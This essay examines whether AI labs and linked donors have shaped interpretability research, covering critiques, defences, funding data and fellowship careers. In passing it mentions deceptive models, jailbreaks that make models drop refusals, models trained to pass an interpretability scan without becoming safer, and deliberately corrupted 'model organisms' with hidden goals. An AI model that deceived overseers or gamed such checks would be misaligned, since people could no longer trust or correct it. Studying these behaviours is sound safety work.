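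They argue that interpretability has a poor record because advanced models are too complex to explain briefly. The parameters of an advanced model fill terabytes, but a person can only take in an explanation of about a paragraph, which would leave out the unusual cases where the risks often are. They cite several methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. In one test, saliency maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values, so the maps were not showing what the model had learned. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on a different data set it responded to other kinds. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. More recently, sparse autoencoders did worse than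 a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and DeepMind made them a lower priority.

These cases are about whether the methods work, not who made the field popular. Hendrycks and Hiscott don't identify any grantmaker, grant or decision that favoured interpretability because Anthropic wanted it to. They mention *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling for more work on the subject. The essay shows what Anthropic's leadership wants, but it appeared in April 2025, after the field had already grown, so it can't explain that growth. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, repeated the accusation and described the close social ties between donors, safety researchers and lab staff, but it didn't trace any funding decision to those ties.

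There is some evidence that Anthropic helps to set the field's agenda. Anthropic and Goodfire organised a meeting of academic and industry researchers in August 2025, called "Interpretability: the next 5 years", and invited participants to write short discussion papers. One of these, Christopher Potts's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), discusses the scepticism and dismissal that people in the field often meet. Convening such a meeting can influence what participants think about, though this is a much weaker form of influence than controlling their funding. DeepMind's retreat from sparse autoencoders in March 2025 suggests that other labs don't simply follow Anthropic's enthusiasm.

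Hendrycks and Hiscott also give a second explanation, which does not involve Anthropic or its donors. AI researchers tend to be mathematically inclined, and many of them like the idea of a complete, detailed account of how a system works. If that is why people join the field, a change of funders would not make it much less attractive.

### What they would study instead

The critics agree that interpretability absorbs too much effort, but they differ widely on where that effort should go. Segerie wants technical work that makes regulation effective, such as methods for audits and benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. He would also like researchers to keep models reasoning in plain English, so that people can monitor what a model writes without probing its internals. He thinks two makers of videos about AI, Rob Miles and AI Explained, have plausibly reduced risk more than all interpretability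 research combined. Overall, he wants to slow capabilities down by building a safety culture, which few labs would pay for. His case for redirecting effort depends on his claim that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. Richard Ngo, whose reply to Segerie's post began "Strong disagree", is among those who reject this outright, as does *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*.

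The rocket post has no such list. It advises people to work out for themselves, away from commercial pressure, what would prevent disaster, and then choose work towards that. It is sympathetic to the older tradition of philosophy and mathematics, which has little to offer a company selling a product.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons instead of single neurons or circuits. They call it top-down interpretability, so following their advice would keep most of the money and people within the broader field. Hendrycks works on it himself, and the essay reports that he and his colleagues have used it to make models more honest and more resistant to attacks, and to remove dangerous knowledge from them. Companies would want most of these properties in their products. If researchers are suspected of choosing methods because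 they suit the labs, representation engineering deserves at least as much suspicion as the study of circuits.

Casper wants researchers to stay in interpretability but do more engineering. On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023), he argued for a mix of basic science and practical tools, with more people working on the tools in case very powerful systems arrive soon. He thinks a tool should find and fix faults in real models better than existing methods do. A lab that built such a tool would have a good answer to the charge of safety-washing, but plex expects labs to use tools of this kind to build stronger models.

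## The argument that the field grew on its merits and needs the labs

Defenders of interpretability think the field's liveliness and its close ties to a few companies have a simpler explanation than critics offer. Researchers prefer problems on which they can make progress, and those companies own the most important models. This is a good reply to the suspicion that labs favour interpretability because it makes them money, but a weaker one to the claim that they influence which questions researchers ask.

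### Clear projects and quick feedback

The plainest version of the defence appears in the comments on *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, plex's comparison of the field with the moon programme. One commenter argued that interpretability is popular because researchers can define a project clearly, get results, and learn quickly whether an idea worked. Most other research that might help align a superhuman system lacks these advantages, and the commenter called it "utterly soul grinding" to work on. A student can find out within a month whether a probe detects lies, but after a month spent on what it would mean for a superhuman system to have stable goals, the student may not even know whether the time was wasted.

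Another commenter had talked to a fair number of people entering the field, who described the same attraction. Interpretability was easier to understand than other alignment research, its projects were cleaner, and it seemed less weird to an academic. plex replied that this was a large part of the explanation and might, along with career capital, be the main cause. This was a considerable concession, because plex's post had pointed to the labs' interest in building stronger models.

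The commenter who talked about feedback also argued that, as of 2024, nobody had used interpretability to make a major contribution to capabilities that would not have happened anyway. This probably counted against it when labs decided what to fund. plex asked how anyone outside a lab's training team could be sure, which is a fair question, since a company with a secret improvement has no reason to announce it.

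Another commenter argued that Chris Olah's work had shaped how many people think about neural networks and so must have helped capabilities indirectly, just as a popular linear algebra textbook has surely improved machine learning although nobody can name the result it produced. The first commenter made the good point that companies that follow incentives tend to neglect work whose benefits spread to everyone and can't be traced, so even if Olah's ideas helped the whole industry, that would not explain why one lab pays for them. The reply was that successful companies do invest for the long term, and that safety research can attract talent and make a company look responsible to regulators. This may be true, but it replaces plex's explanation with one about recruitment and reputation.

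Another commenter doubted that mechanistic interpretability gets much more money because of its direct commercial value. They guessed that commercial usefulness explains less than half of the funding for lab staff who work on preventing an AI takeover, but based this only on personal experience and a sense of what these teams do. They were still sympathetic to the view that commercial incentives drive a high fraction of safety work at AI companies, and that this work hardly reduces the risk of a takeover. Commercially useful projects get more support inside a company, which unconsciously leads some researchers to overestimate how much those projects reduce risk. The commenter therefore rejected plex's account of interpretability but accepted much of plex's view of the labs.

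Richard Ngo defended the preference for tractable work as good scientific method. In his reply to Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, he complained that alignment researchers reason too much backwards from the outcome they want and too little forwards from investigations that give useful feedback. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. He agreed, though, that junior researchers were probably putting too much weight on interpretability.

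If "merits" means practical results, the field grew too early for this defence to work. After the first promising results with sparse autoencoders, one participant in the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* still said that the work seemed very far from useful and failed to explain much of what models do. Many beginners were already entering the field by then. They may have been right to, because a new field can be promising long before it is useful, but promise is much easier than results to misjudge and for an enthusiastic company to talk up.

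### What only the companies can do

Olah thinks it is necessary to work with the largest models. He discussed this view on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, in the episode *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021). The safety argument is that open-weight models help with general questions, but if the worry is that a particular model is deceiving its users, usually only its developer can look inside it.

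Researchers can study many general questions without a large model, but someone still has to check the findings on large ones. On AXRP in 2023, Neel Nanda described how researchers at Anthropic had found induction heads, a simple circuit that models use to track information across long stretches of text, in models with only two layers. They then found the circuit in every transformer (the standard design for language models) they checked, up to about 13 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion. When the interviewer asked whether such findings would hold for very different future models, Nanda said he was confused about that too.

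Nanda, who now runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, makes a stronger case about getting safety tools into use. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the people who decide what goes into a major model care about four things: whether a technique solves a problem they have, what side effects it has, what it costs to run, and how hard it is to implement. Outsiders often overlook some of these. For example, a monitor that flags criminal requests is useless if it also keeps flagging ordinary users, and researchers often don't check for that in their papers.

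He illustrated the last difficulty with an imagined "Golden Rule Gemini", a version of Google's model with its concept of ethical behaviour turned up. Anthropic had done something similar with the Golden Gate Bridge, producing a model that brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. The change would add very little computation, but engineers would have to alter highly optimised code that many other teams share, and those teams would have to check whether it broke anything of theirs.

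He therefore advises outside researchers to try to convince a lab's safety team, which can then test the idea properly and argue for it internally. He praises Redwood and METR, two independent safety organisations, for talking to lab staff throughout their projects. The advice is sensible for anyone who wants a tool to be used, but following it means choosing and shaping projects with the labs' needs in mind, a form of steering that a defender of the labs openly recommends. According to the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, METR's Beth Barnes thinks many researchers would have more freedom outside the companies, but Wiblin worried that their techniques might then never reach a real model.

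### Amodei's case that safety and profit agree

Amodei, whose company has more at stake in the subject than most, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that many of the risks of AI are hard to manage because nobody can see how models work. He compared questioning a model about its intentions to asking a suspect whether he is a terrorist. Because nobody can catch a model planning to deceive, arguments about power-seeking AI remain theoretical, and they convince some people but seem ridiculous to others. Misuse is also hard to prevent because developers find jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, only by coming across them. Seeing inside the model might let developers block jailbreaks systematically.

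Dario Amodei wants something like a brain scan that would find a wide range of faults before a company releases a model. In April 2025 he was ready to bet that interpretability would make this possible within five to ten years. He also thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, so he described a race between interpretability and the models' intelligence. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

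Amodei urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more on interpretability, and told academics that the subject suits them because much of it doesn't need a huge computing budget. He mentioned that Anthropic was hiring and was investing in interpretability start-ups. He also told rival companies that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a "unique advantage", especially in industries that will pay for explanations of decisions, and that any competitor who disliked the idea should invest too. He gave mortgage lending as an example of a use that models' opacity blocks, because the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions.

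He doesn't explain at length why the safety and commercial motives should agree, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. If nobody understands how a model works, its developer can't rule out that it has a dangerous motive, and a bank can't know how badly it might err. One advance could help with both problems. Companies then have a profit motive to pay for safety tools, and competition leads their rivals to do the same. He needs commercial incentives to favor safety because he doubts that anyone can restrain the industry, and he compares slowing it down to stopping a freight train with a toe.

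Commercial and safety needs overlap only partly. A lender needs a satisfactory account of thousands of ordinary decisions, while a safety team needs to find the one plan that a model is concealing. A tool could do the lender's job well and still miss that plan. Amodei's wish for other labs to join the work also conflicts with his wish for an advantage, which would disappear once rivals had tools as good as Anthropic's.

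His footnotes contain a more serious conflict between safety and profit, at least in the short run. He compares interpretability to a test set, the data that developers keep out of training so that they can measure how well a model handles examples it hasn't seen. If they train a model to look good in the scan, it may learn to pass the scan without becoming any safer, so he advises them to be very reluctant to do this with models that customers will use. A company with a fault to fix and a launch date to meet would be tempted to do it anyway.

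Nanda defends the overlap more carefully. He says safety work that does nothing to improve a model is probably bad safety work, because its purpose is to make models do what people want, and customers want that too. He thinks researchers should ask whether their work helps safety more than it helps capabilities generally. But he doesn't expect the market to supply the right tools on its own. When a fault becomes urgent, a company usually adds training examples of the correct behaviour. This often works, but he thinks it would fail against deception, and people in a hurry have little patience for less proven methods. So his argument requires safety teams to have some independence from commercial demands. He reports that his own team has a lot of autonomy and can prepare for problems it expects to become pressing in six to twelve months, though he is describing his own employer.

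Amodei also suggests that universities have undervalued the subject. He complains of cultural resistance in academia and was concerned by reports that ICML, a major conference, had rejected a popular mechanistic interpretability workshop on what looked like pretexts. If he is right, companies deserve credit for backing work that academics had dismissed. But the evidence is thin, and NeurIPS hosted a mechanistic interpretability workshop that December. Some of the resistance may also be ordinary disagreement. Potts, for example, often hears an objection like Hendrycks and Hiscott's about the complexity of advanced models.

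### What researchers say about their motives

Nanda told AXRP in 2023 that he worked on interpretability because it was "really fun", which mattered a lot to him, and because it was important for safety. He also worried that if he did harm, it would most likely be by helping to improve capabilities. In *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, an interview with The Inside View that year, he said it would be embarrassing if AI killed everyone and people could have looked inside it but had hardly tried.

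His career fits these statements. He had an offer from the trading firm Jane Street, but took a gap year instead to do three AI safety internships, none of which he much enjoyed. Then Olah offered him a job on Anthropic's interpretability team, and he "fell in love with the field". Money doesn't explain that decision well. But Anthropic had a good deal to do with where he ended up, because he was already committed to trying AI safety and its offer took him into interpretability.

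Olah's stated reason is mostly wonder. He told 80,000 Hours that if an alien organism landed on Earth and could do what neural networks do, everybody would be falling over themselves to find out how. He also had safety in mind. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which Evan Hubinger wrote in 2019 when Olah led a team at OpenAI, explains Olah's ideas about how interpretability could help make very capable systems safe. Both motives therefore predate Anthropic, though Olah was working for one company or another throughout.

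David Bau of Northeastern University defended curiosity-driven research in a talk at the NeurIPS workshop, responding to a new policy at Google DeepMind, where Nanda's team had decided to judge its work by practical tests. In *In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau (2025) sorts his lab's research into three kinds: detecting deception, teaching people things that AI systems have learned, and investigating what thinking is, now that humans have a second example of it to take apart. He considers the teaching work the most important and too rare.

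Bau defends that last kind with the story of Galileo, who ground lenses from Venetian glass and built a telescope that magnified twenty times. It showed ships hours before the naked eye could, and Venice's senators, seeing its military value, doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, which had no military use, and saw the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he had long been working on the great questions of his day. Bau revised the post to say more about those questions.

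The story is useful for thinking about capture, perhaps more than Bau intended. The senators paid for a way to see ships and got astronomy as well, because they did not control where Galileo pointed the telescope. Similarly, a lab that pays for interpretability does no harm to curiosity if it does not control what researchers study. The stated motives of Nanda, Olah and Bau can't show whether this condition holds, even if all three are sincere, because a company can get the work it values by hiring people who already want to do it, without changing anyone's motives.

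### Who decides what counts as traction

When defenders say that interpretability has traction, they may mean that experiments give clear answers, or that the results impress people. Only the second depends on who is paying, because the labs are an important part of the audience. One commenter on the rocket post thought the field attracted people largely because it lets them show that they have done real work on alignment, and blamed the same incentive for slow progress in academia. plex's later review of the post acknowledged that the labs find such work easy to judge.

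Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders with a simple baseline, a probe, at detecting harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks that neither had met in training. The probe beat the sparse autoencoders, and Nanda told 80,000 Hours it did so well that he warned people against being too impressed. Managers could not have changed the result to suit their preferences, and it went against a method the company had invested in. The researchers also learned that a jailbroken model still represented the request as harmful, but that this no longer led it to refuse.

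But a company that must police requests from an enormous number of users has an obvious reason to choose this test. A researcher who mainly wanted to understand models might have judged the autoencoders by whether they revealed anything people did not already know. That test would have been harder to run, but the autoencoders might have done better on it.

The policy Bau was responding to makes such tests the general rule. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described his team's move away from reverse-engineering whole models and towards testable tasks on current ones. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team asks researchers to pick a goal that would help advanced AI go well, and a "proxy task" that shows whether they are getting closer to it. One example is finding the hidden goal of a model that colleagues have deliberately corrupted.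 The team still welcomes curiosity-driven projects, but says they too should show their value on a proxy task.

None of the team's examples is a sales target, so the bar is not straightforwardly commercial. The objections are about what gets lost. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* endorses the shift but warns that the harder researchers optimise a proxy, the further it tends to drift from the real goal. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that a tool can be useful without providing any understanding, and that researchers should be honest about whether they are pursuing usefulness or understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted what their theories would be good for, let alone met a ten-year deadline.

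Nanda, who has mentored about 50 researchers, tells applicants that labs care more about a research record if it is relevant to frontier language models. This puts pressure on people who want jobs at the labs to do such research. *The Pea, the Mouse, and the LLM* describes the same pressure on a researcher who presents results on small models and keeps being asked whether they will apply to large ones. The question is scientifically reasonable, but it favours researchers with access to large models, most of whom work for companies or depend on what companies release.

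Traction is therefore a good reply to plex, because it explains the field's popularity without any plan to make models stronger. It is only a partial reply to the steering claim. The commenter who first made the argument also said that labs choose what to fund partly by what appeals to their research leaders and by which good researchers happen to be available. That is still steering, even if nobody intends any harm. The same commenter often complains that alignment researchers look where it is easiest to look rather than where the answers are likely to be.

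Defenders would have a stronger case if people outside the labs independently chose the same problems as the labs. Bau's preferences suggest they might not, since he thinks the field does too little to teach people what AI systems know. But the paper he recommends on that subject, by Lisa Schut and colleagues, came out of Google DeepMind. They found chess problems that the company's AlphaZero system could solve and grandmasters could not, then taught the grandmasters the strategic idea behind the solutions. Nanda admires the paper as much as Bau does, and in 2025 he knew of no other example of people extracting superhuman knowledge from a model.

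## Who pays for interpretability, and whether money sets its questions

A lab doesn't have to change researchers' minds if it hires people who already want to do the work it values, but it still has to pay them. Labs don't publish their interpretability budgets, so how much they pay is mostly unknown. Grants from philanthropists and governments are better documented, so arguments about who funds the field tend to focus on them, though they are probably the smaller part of the funding.

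### What the companies spend

The labs' published papers give some idea of where they put their safety money. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It classes 19 of them, or 24 per cent, as mechanistic interpretability, second only to research on training models with human feedback, which had 31. Most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic.

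The number of papers is a rough guide to cost, since one paper may take a single researcher a month and another may take a large team a year. But company research is expensive whatever its output. According to Transformer, the average stipend for a computer science PhD student is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. A lab could therefore spend five times as much on pay as a university with an interpretability team of the same size, before computing costs. Companies also support outside researchers in ways that don't appear as grants, such as releasing open-weight models.

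### What donors and governments give

A dataset released in July 2026 lists 323 dated and sourced events in the history of AI safety from 2005 to June 2026. It includes 79 grants totaling $763.6 million. Philanthropists gave about $415 million, governments $339 million, and an industry-led fund the remaining $9 million. The compiler counted venture capital, such as the $50 million invested in Goodfire, separately because investors expect a return.

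The table shows the main sources of grants for technical safety research. The figure for Coefficient Giving comes from Transformer, and the others come from the dataset.

| Source | Amount | Period | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | over $205 million | January 2024 to late 2025 | Groups working on the transition to advanced AI |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $144 million | 2020 to 2025 | Many kinds of safety work |
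| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 2025 | The science of evaluating models |
| AI Safety Fund | $9.2 million | 2024 to 2025 | Biological, cyber and agent evaluations |
| UK AI Security Institute | about $159 million | since 2023 | A national programme and research grants |
| US National Science Foundation | $20 million | one programme | Safe learning systems |

None of these totals is for interpretability alone, and they aren't fully comparable. Most of the British figure is a £100 million budget announced by the government, rather than a count of money researchers have received. Of the National Science Foundation's $20 million, $5 million came from Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who also contributes to the AI Safety Fund.

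The AI Safety Fund gives some idea of what the labs will jointly pay outsiders to study. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes a fund of more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic partners including Schmidt Sciences. The independent Meridian Institute administers it. The first grants went to researchers the fund had approached, for work on evaluations, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and benchmarks.

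The forum did not name interpretability as a priority. The fund also supports only research on deployed versions of the most advanced models, and most outsiders can query these models but cannot examine their internals. The fund is therefore a poor way to draw independent researchers into interpretability, if the labs wanted to do that. They may prefer to keep that research in-house, where they control access to the models.

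Coefficient Giving has been more open to funding interpretability. In 2025, while it was still called Open Philanthropy, it announced a roughly $40 million call for technical safety proposals, and several of the research areas were interpretability topics, including the use of a model's activations to monitor it. The size of the call doesn't show how the funder divided the money, and even its total spending is uncertain. For 2024, the dataset records about $28 million from Open Philanthropy for technical safety, while the organisation itself reports about $50 million.

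### Whether attention runs 37 times ahead of money

Grants labelled "interpretability" total only $1.04 million in the dataset, against $96.7 million for evaluations. The dataset's count of papers on mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders and probing rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. The compiler concluded that interpretability receives about 37 times as much scientific attention as one would expect from its grants. If that were right, the field would look severely short of money, and it would be hard to argue that donors' funding had caused its growth.

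The figure comes from comparing papers per dollar in one subject with papers per dollar across AI safety:

R = (p / m) ÷ (P / M)

Here p is the number of interpretability papers and m is the interpretability grant money, while P and M are the totals for all subjects. A value of 1 would mean that interpretability has as many papers per grant dollar as safety research in general.

The problem is that p counts papers by everyone, while m counts only one kind of money. Lab staff write some of the papers, but m excludes their salaries, as well as the university salaries of academics who work on interpretability without a safety grant. If Anthropic hired 50 more interpretability researchers and they published 100 papers, R would go up and interpretability would look even more underfunded, although Anthropic had spent much more on it.

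Because m is so small, R is also very sensitive to omissions. If M is the $680 million of grants that the dataset assigns to a particular subject, one missing interpretability grant of $1 million would cut R from 37 to about 19. Missing grants worth $10 million would cut it to about 3.5, and with $40 million interpretability would be no worse off than the average subject. A few awards from the 2025 call could therefore change R greatly.

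Omissions on this scale are likely. The dataset lists another $83.6 million in grants without a specific subject. Open Philanthropy's annual totals come to about $304.5 million, but only $176.8 million of its money appears as individual grants. If 1 per cent of the difference went to interpretability, it would more than double the $1.04 million. The compiler classes a further $326.1 million as field-building, which includes fellowships, and some fellows work on interpretability.

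The compiler also writes that interpretability depends almost entirely on a single funder. This may be true of the labelled grants, but researchers on a lab's payroll don't need grants. The dataset is better evidence of how donors describe their spending than of how the field is funded. It does make it less plausible that donors created the boom through interpretability grants, as one version of the capture argument holds. If philanthropists helped to create it, they probably did so by funding training and giving organisations general support.

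### Donors who own part of a lab

Some philanthropic donors have owned part of a lab, which gives critics who count philanthropy as industry money firmer evidence than shared opinions. According to the Austrian magazine trend, Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, backed Anthropic's first funding round. Moskovitz is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* puts the round, which Tallinn led in May 2021, at $124 million. The exchange FTX, whose founder set up the Future Fund, later invested $500 million in Anthropic. FTX's stake was sold for $884 million in 2024 to help repay its customers, so that tie no longer exists.

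Tallinn still had a stake in Anthropic in September 2025, through his investment firm Metaplanet, but the size of the stake is not public. He told the Estonian press that several later funding rounds had considerably diluted it. Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) gives Anthropic's valuation in the first round as $623 million. When the company listed on the stock market in November 2026, it was worth $1.5 trillion, about 2,400 times as much. If later rounds had cut an early investor's share by two-thirds, each $1 million invested in 2021 would still have become about $800 million.

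A donor who holds Anthropic shares loses money if research frightens away the company's customers. This is an ordinary conflict of interest, even if the donor has no bad motives. A higher share price makes the donor richer if he owns the shares personally. If he has given them to a charity, the charity has more to spend, so its grantees also have a reason to hope that Anthropic does well.

These donors have little power over the company. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that a single special share, which the seven founders jointly control, carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. A trust with five financially disinterested trustees chooses a majority of the board. So the main worry is that Anthropic's success could influence what the donors fund. There is much less reason to worry that the donors could tell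 Anthropic what to research.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns Google DeepMind and is one of Anthropic's largest backers, so competition between the two labs may protect independent researchers less than hoped. A researcher who falls out with one lab can still study the other's models, but Alphabet profits from both.

The personal ties are at least as close as the financial ones. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy with Cari Tuna and her husband, Moskovitz. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, and Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in March 2017.

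These ties give some support to Hendrycks and Hiscott's accusation about "associated grantmakers", but they don't show that Anthropic's interests decided any particular grant. Some evidence also points the other way. Coefficient Giving funds Transformer, which repeated the accusation, and it would be unlikely to do that if it were determined to protect its friends.

The direction of the money may soon reverse, making a lab's founders the field's largest potential donors. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. One per cent of the founders' pledge would exceed all the grants in the July 2026 dataset combined.

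One of the seven is Chris Olah, who gave mechanistic interpretability its name. Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares than CEO* puts his holding at about 242.9 million shares. The founders hold similar amounts, so his stake was worth roughly $20 billion at the listing. The money is only pledged, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety or to interpretability. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. But if even a small part reaches interpretability, outside researchers could come to depend on Anthropic for grants as well as models.

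### Whether the questions follow the money

The most direct sign of a lab influencing a donor's questions dates from 2021, when Open Philanthropy invited proposals for research on aligning deep learning systems. Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead, who ran the call, credited the interpretability section to Olah, who had already co-founded Anthropic. In it he asked for research that would help people reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms they could understand, which was his own research programme.

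Olah, an employee of one lab, described what Coefficient Giving, a major donor, wanted from everyone else, which is steering in a fairly literal sense. He was also the obvious person to ask, because a donor supporting a young field needs advice from somebody in it, and few people knew the subject as well. The call may have changed some applicants' plans, or it may have attracted people who already agreed with him. Coefficient Giving could help settle this by comparing the applications with the same people's earlier work.

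A sudden loss of funding could provide similar evidence. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the Future Fund's grants stopped, and recipients had to return some of the money. The number of interpretability papers still rose, from 81 in 2022 to 125 in 2023. But the field may have received little from FTX, and other donors may have replaced the lost funding. A better test would be whether researchers who lost grants changed subject more often than similar researchers who kept theirs.

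Much more data is available on AI research as a whole. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) examined the funding disclosed in the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share with company funding rose from 0.6 per cent in 1998 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022.

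| Funding in the acknowledgements | Papers | Median citations | Average age of works cited, 2018–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 4.79 years |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 4.92 years |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 5.03 years |

Other researchers clearly cite company-funded papers more, but the study's best-known comparison exaggerates the gap. It reports that 12 per cent of company-funded papers have a high citation impact, against 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. These percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. A group has an h-index of 570 if 570 of its papers have at least 570 citations each. This number normally grows more slowly than the group does, so the percentage tends to fall as a group gets larger, even if its papers are no worse. The median is a fairer measure, and it shows company-funded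 papers getting about twice as many citations as those with public or non-profit funding.

Gnewuch and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.133 between type of funding and citations, and conclude that funding accounts for 13.3 per cent of the variation in citations. But the share of variation explained is usually measured by the square of the correlation, which is about 1.8 per cent here.

The evidence on insularity is weaker than the study's full title suggests. Company-funded papers cite one another more than other papers cite them, by about two percentage points, but publicly funded and unfunded papers favour their own kind even more strongly. Company-funded papers also cite more recent work, but on average it is less than three months newer than the work cited by unfunded papers. The study also measured how widely papers draw on other fields, which bears more directly on whether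 funding steers research. Company-funded papers direct 77 per cent of their citations to the ten fields they cite most, compared with 75 per cent for papers with public or non-profit funding and 72 per cent for unfunded papers.

Even a large difference would have several explanations. Suppose a company gives a grant to a professor, and her next paper gets 300 citations. The company may have chosen her because other researchers already followed her work. It may have supplied software or data that made the paper more useful. Or it may have persuaded her to work on a fashionable subject. Only the last of these would be steering. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare her with an applicant who narrowly missed the same grant. Correlations are still useful for ruling things out, because if company-funded papers had looked just like the others, critics would have found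 it harder to argue that the money changes research.

The study also covers interpretability poorly. Its data stop in 2022, before most of the field's growth, and leave out NeurIPS. Acknowledgements show a company's grants to professors but often omit the salaries it pays its own researchers, because employees seldom thank their employer for a salary. Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research on its own website without peer review, so a study of conferences would miss some of the papers most likely to influence the field. Gnewuch and colleagues suspect that companies are moving away from conferences, which would make this problem worse.

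Delaney and colleagues took a different approach and assessed what the labs stood to gain from each kind of safety research. They thought that interpretability would do little for a lab's reputation with customers but would impress the technical people it wants to hire. A lab that understands its models would have an advantage if governments demanded explanations of AI decisions, but progress in interpretability might also encourage governments to demand them. A better understanding of models could also make it easier to build more useful ones. For this they cite Hyena, a model design by Michael Poli and colleagues that plex also used as evidence in the rocket post.

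Delaney and colleagues also considered a simpler explanation, that interpretability reflects Anthropic's particular history and values. In one passage they credit Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers, apparently from an earlier count. If companies in general had the same incentives to study interpretability, the papers would probably be more evenly spread. Secrecy may also inflate interpretability's share of published research because, as they point out, interpretability is relatively safe to publish, whereas research on resisting attacks can help attackers. A lab that spent equally on both might publish far more on interpretability.

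Delaney and colleagues expected labs to have little reason to build "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise dangerous to study them. Such work could alarm the public and encourage regulation. Their forecast allowed for an exception at Anthropic, whose researchers pioneered the approach, and Anthropic's 2025 hidden-objective experiment did use such a model. A forecast based only on commercial incentives would therefore have been wrong about the lab that matters most for interpretability.

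Delaney and colleagues wanted to help other funders avoid duplicating companies' work. They suggested that universities might be particularly well suited to interpretability, but thought the subjects most likely to need outside money were model organisms, the safety of interacting AI systems, and designs that are safe from the start. A donor who followed this reasoning might give little to interpretability because the labs were already paying for it. That would be a sensible use of the donor's money, but it would leave the labs with an even larger share of the field.

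## Where fellowships and hiring take interpretability researchers

Donors probably did more for interpretability by funding training than by funding research, so their influence depends largely on where the people they trained now work. Paying for a student's first months of research may help build an independent field, or it may save a lab the cost of training a recruit. The two best-known fellowships publish a good deal about their alumni's careers, but their job figures cover all of AI safety and don't separate out interpretability.

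### From a reading group to a research job

Newcomers often start in a student reading group or an online course, such as those BlueDot Impact runs on AI safety. ARENA, where most students chose interpretability projects in 2023, teaches the engineering. The next step is a few months of supervised research at MATS or in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and then they look for a job at a lab or non-profit, a PhD place, or a grant to work independently.

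Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, came in this way. In a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he recalled that the December 2021 pilot had no open applications and about five participants, all from an early AI safety course. By September 2026, 631 researchers had taken part, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*.

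Not everyone takes these stages in order. Johannes Treutlein did MATS in 2022, then began a computer science PhD at Berkeley, and has worked at Anthropic since 2024. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* quotes another participant, who took an idea from the fellowship back to a PhD at Imperial College. Kidd said that the median fellow is 27, about 20 per cent have no bachelor's degree, and about 15 per cent already have a doctorate.

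Competition for places has become intense. Transformer reported a roughly twentyfold rise in MATS applications over three years, or about 2.7 times a year. Kidd gave a slower rate of 1.4 to 1.7 times a year, which would compound to between three and five times over three years. Both could be right if applications grew fastest at the start. Both figures cover every subject MATS offers, including governance and security, so we can't tell from them how much of the increase is for interpretability.

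Jobs have not kept up. Kidd cited an estimate that the AI safety field grows by about 25 per cent a year, but said employers with money to spend still struggle to find good enough candidates. He thinks applicants need technical skill, a finished piece of research, and a reference from somebody the employer trusts. Fellows usually get that reference from their mentor, so a fellow whose mentor works at a lab has a reason to care what the lab thinks, even if a charity pays the stipend.

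### Who pays, who mentors and who chooses

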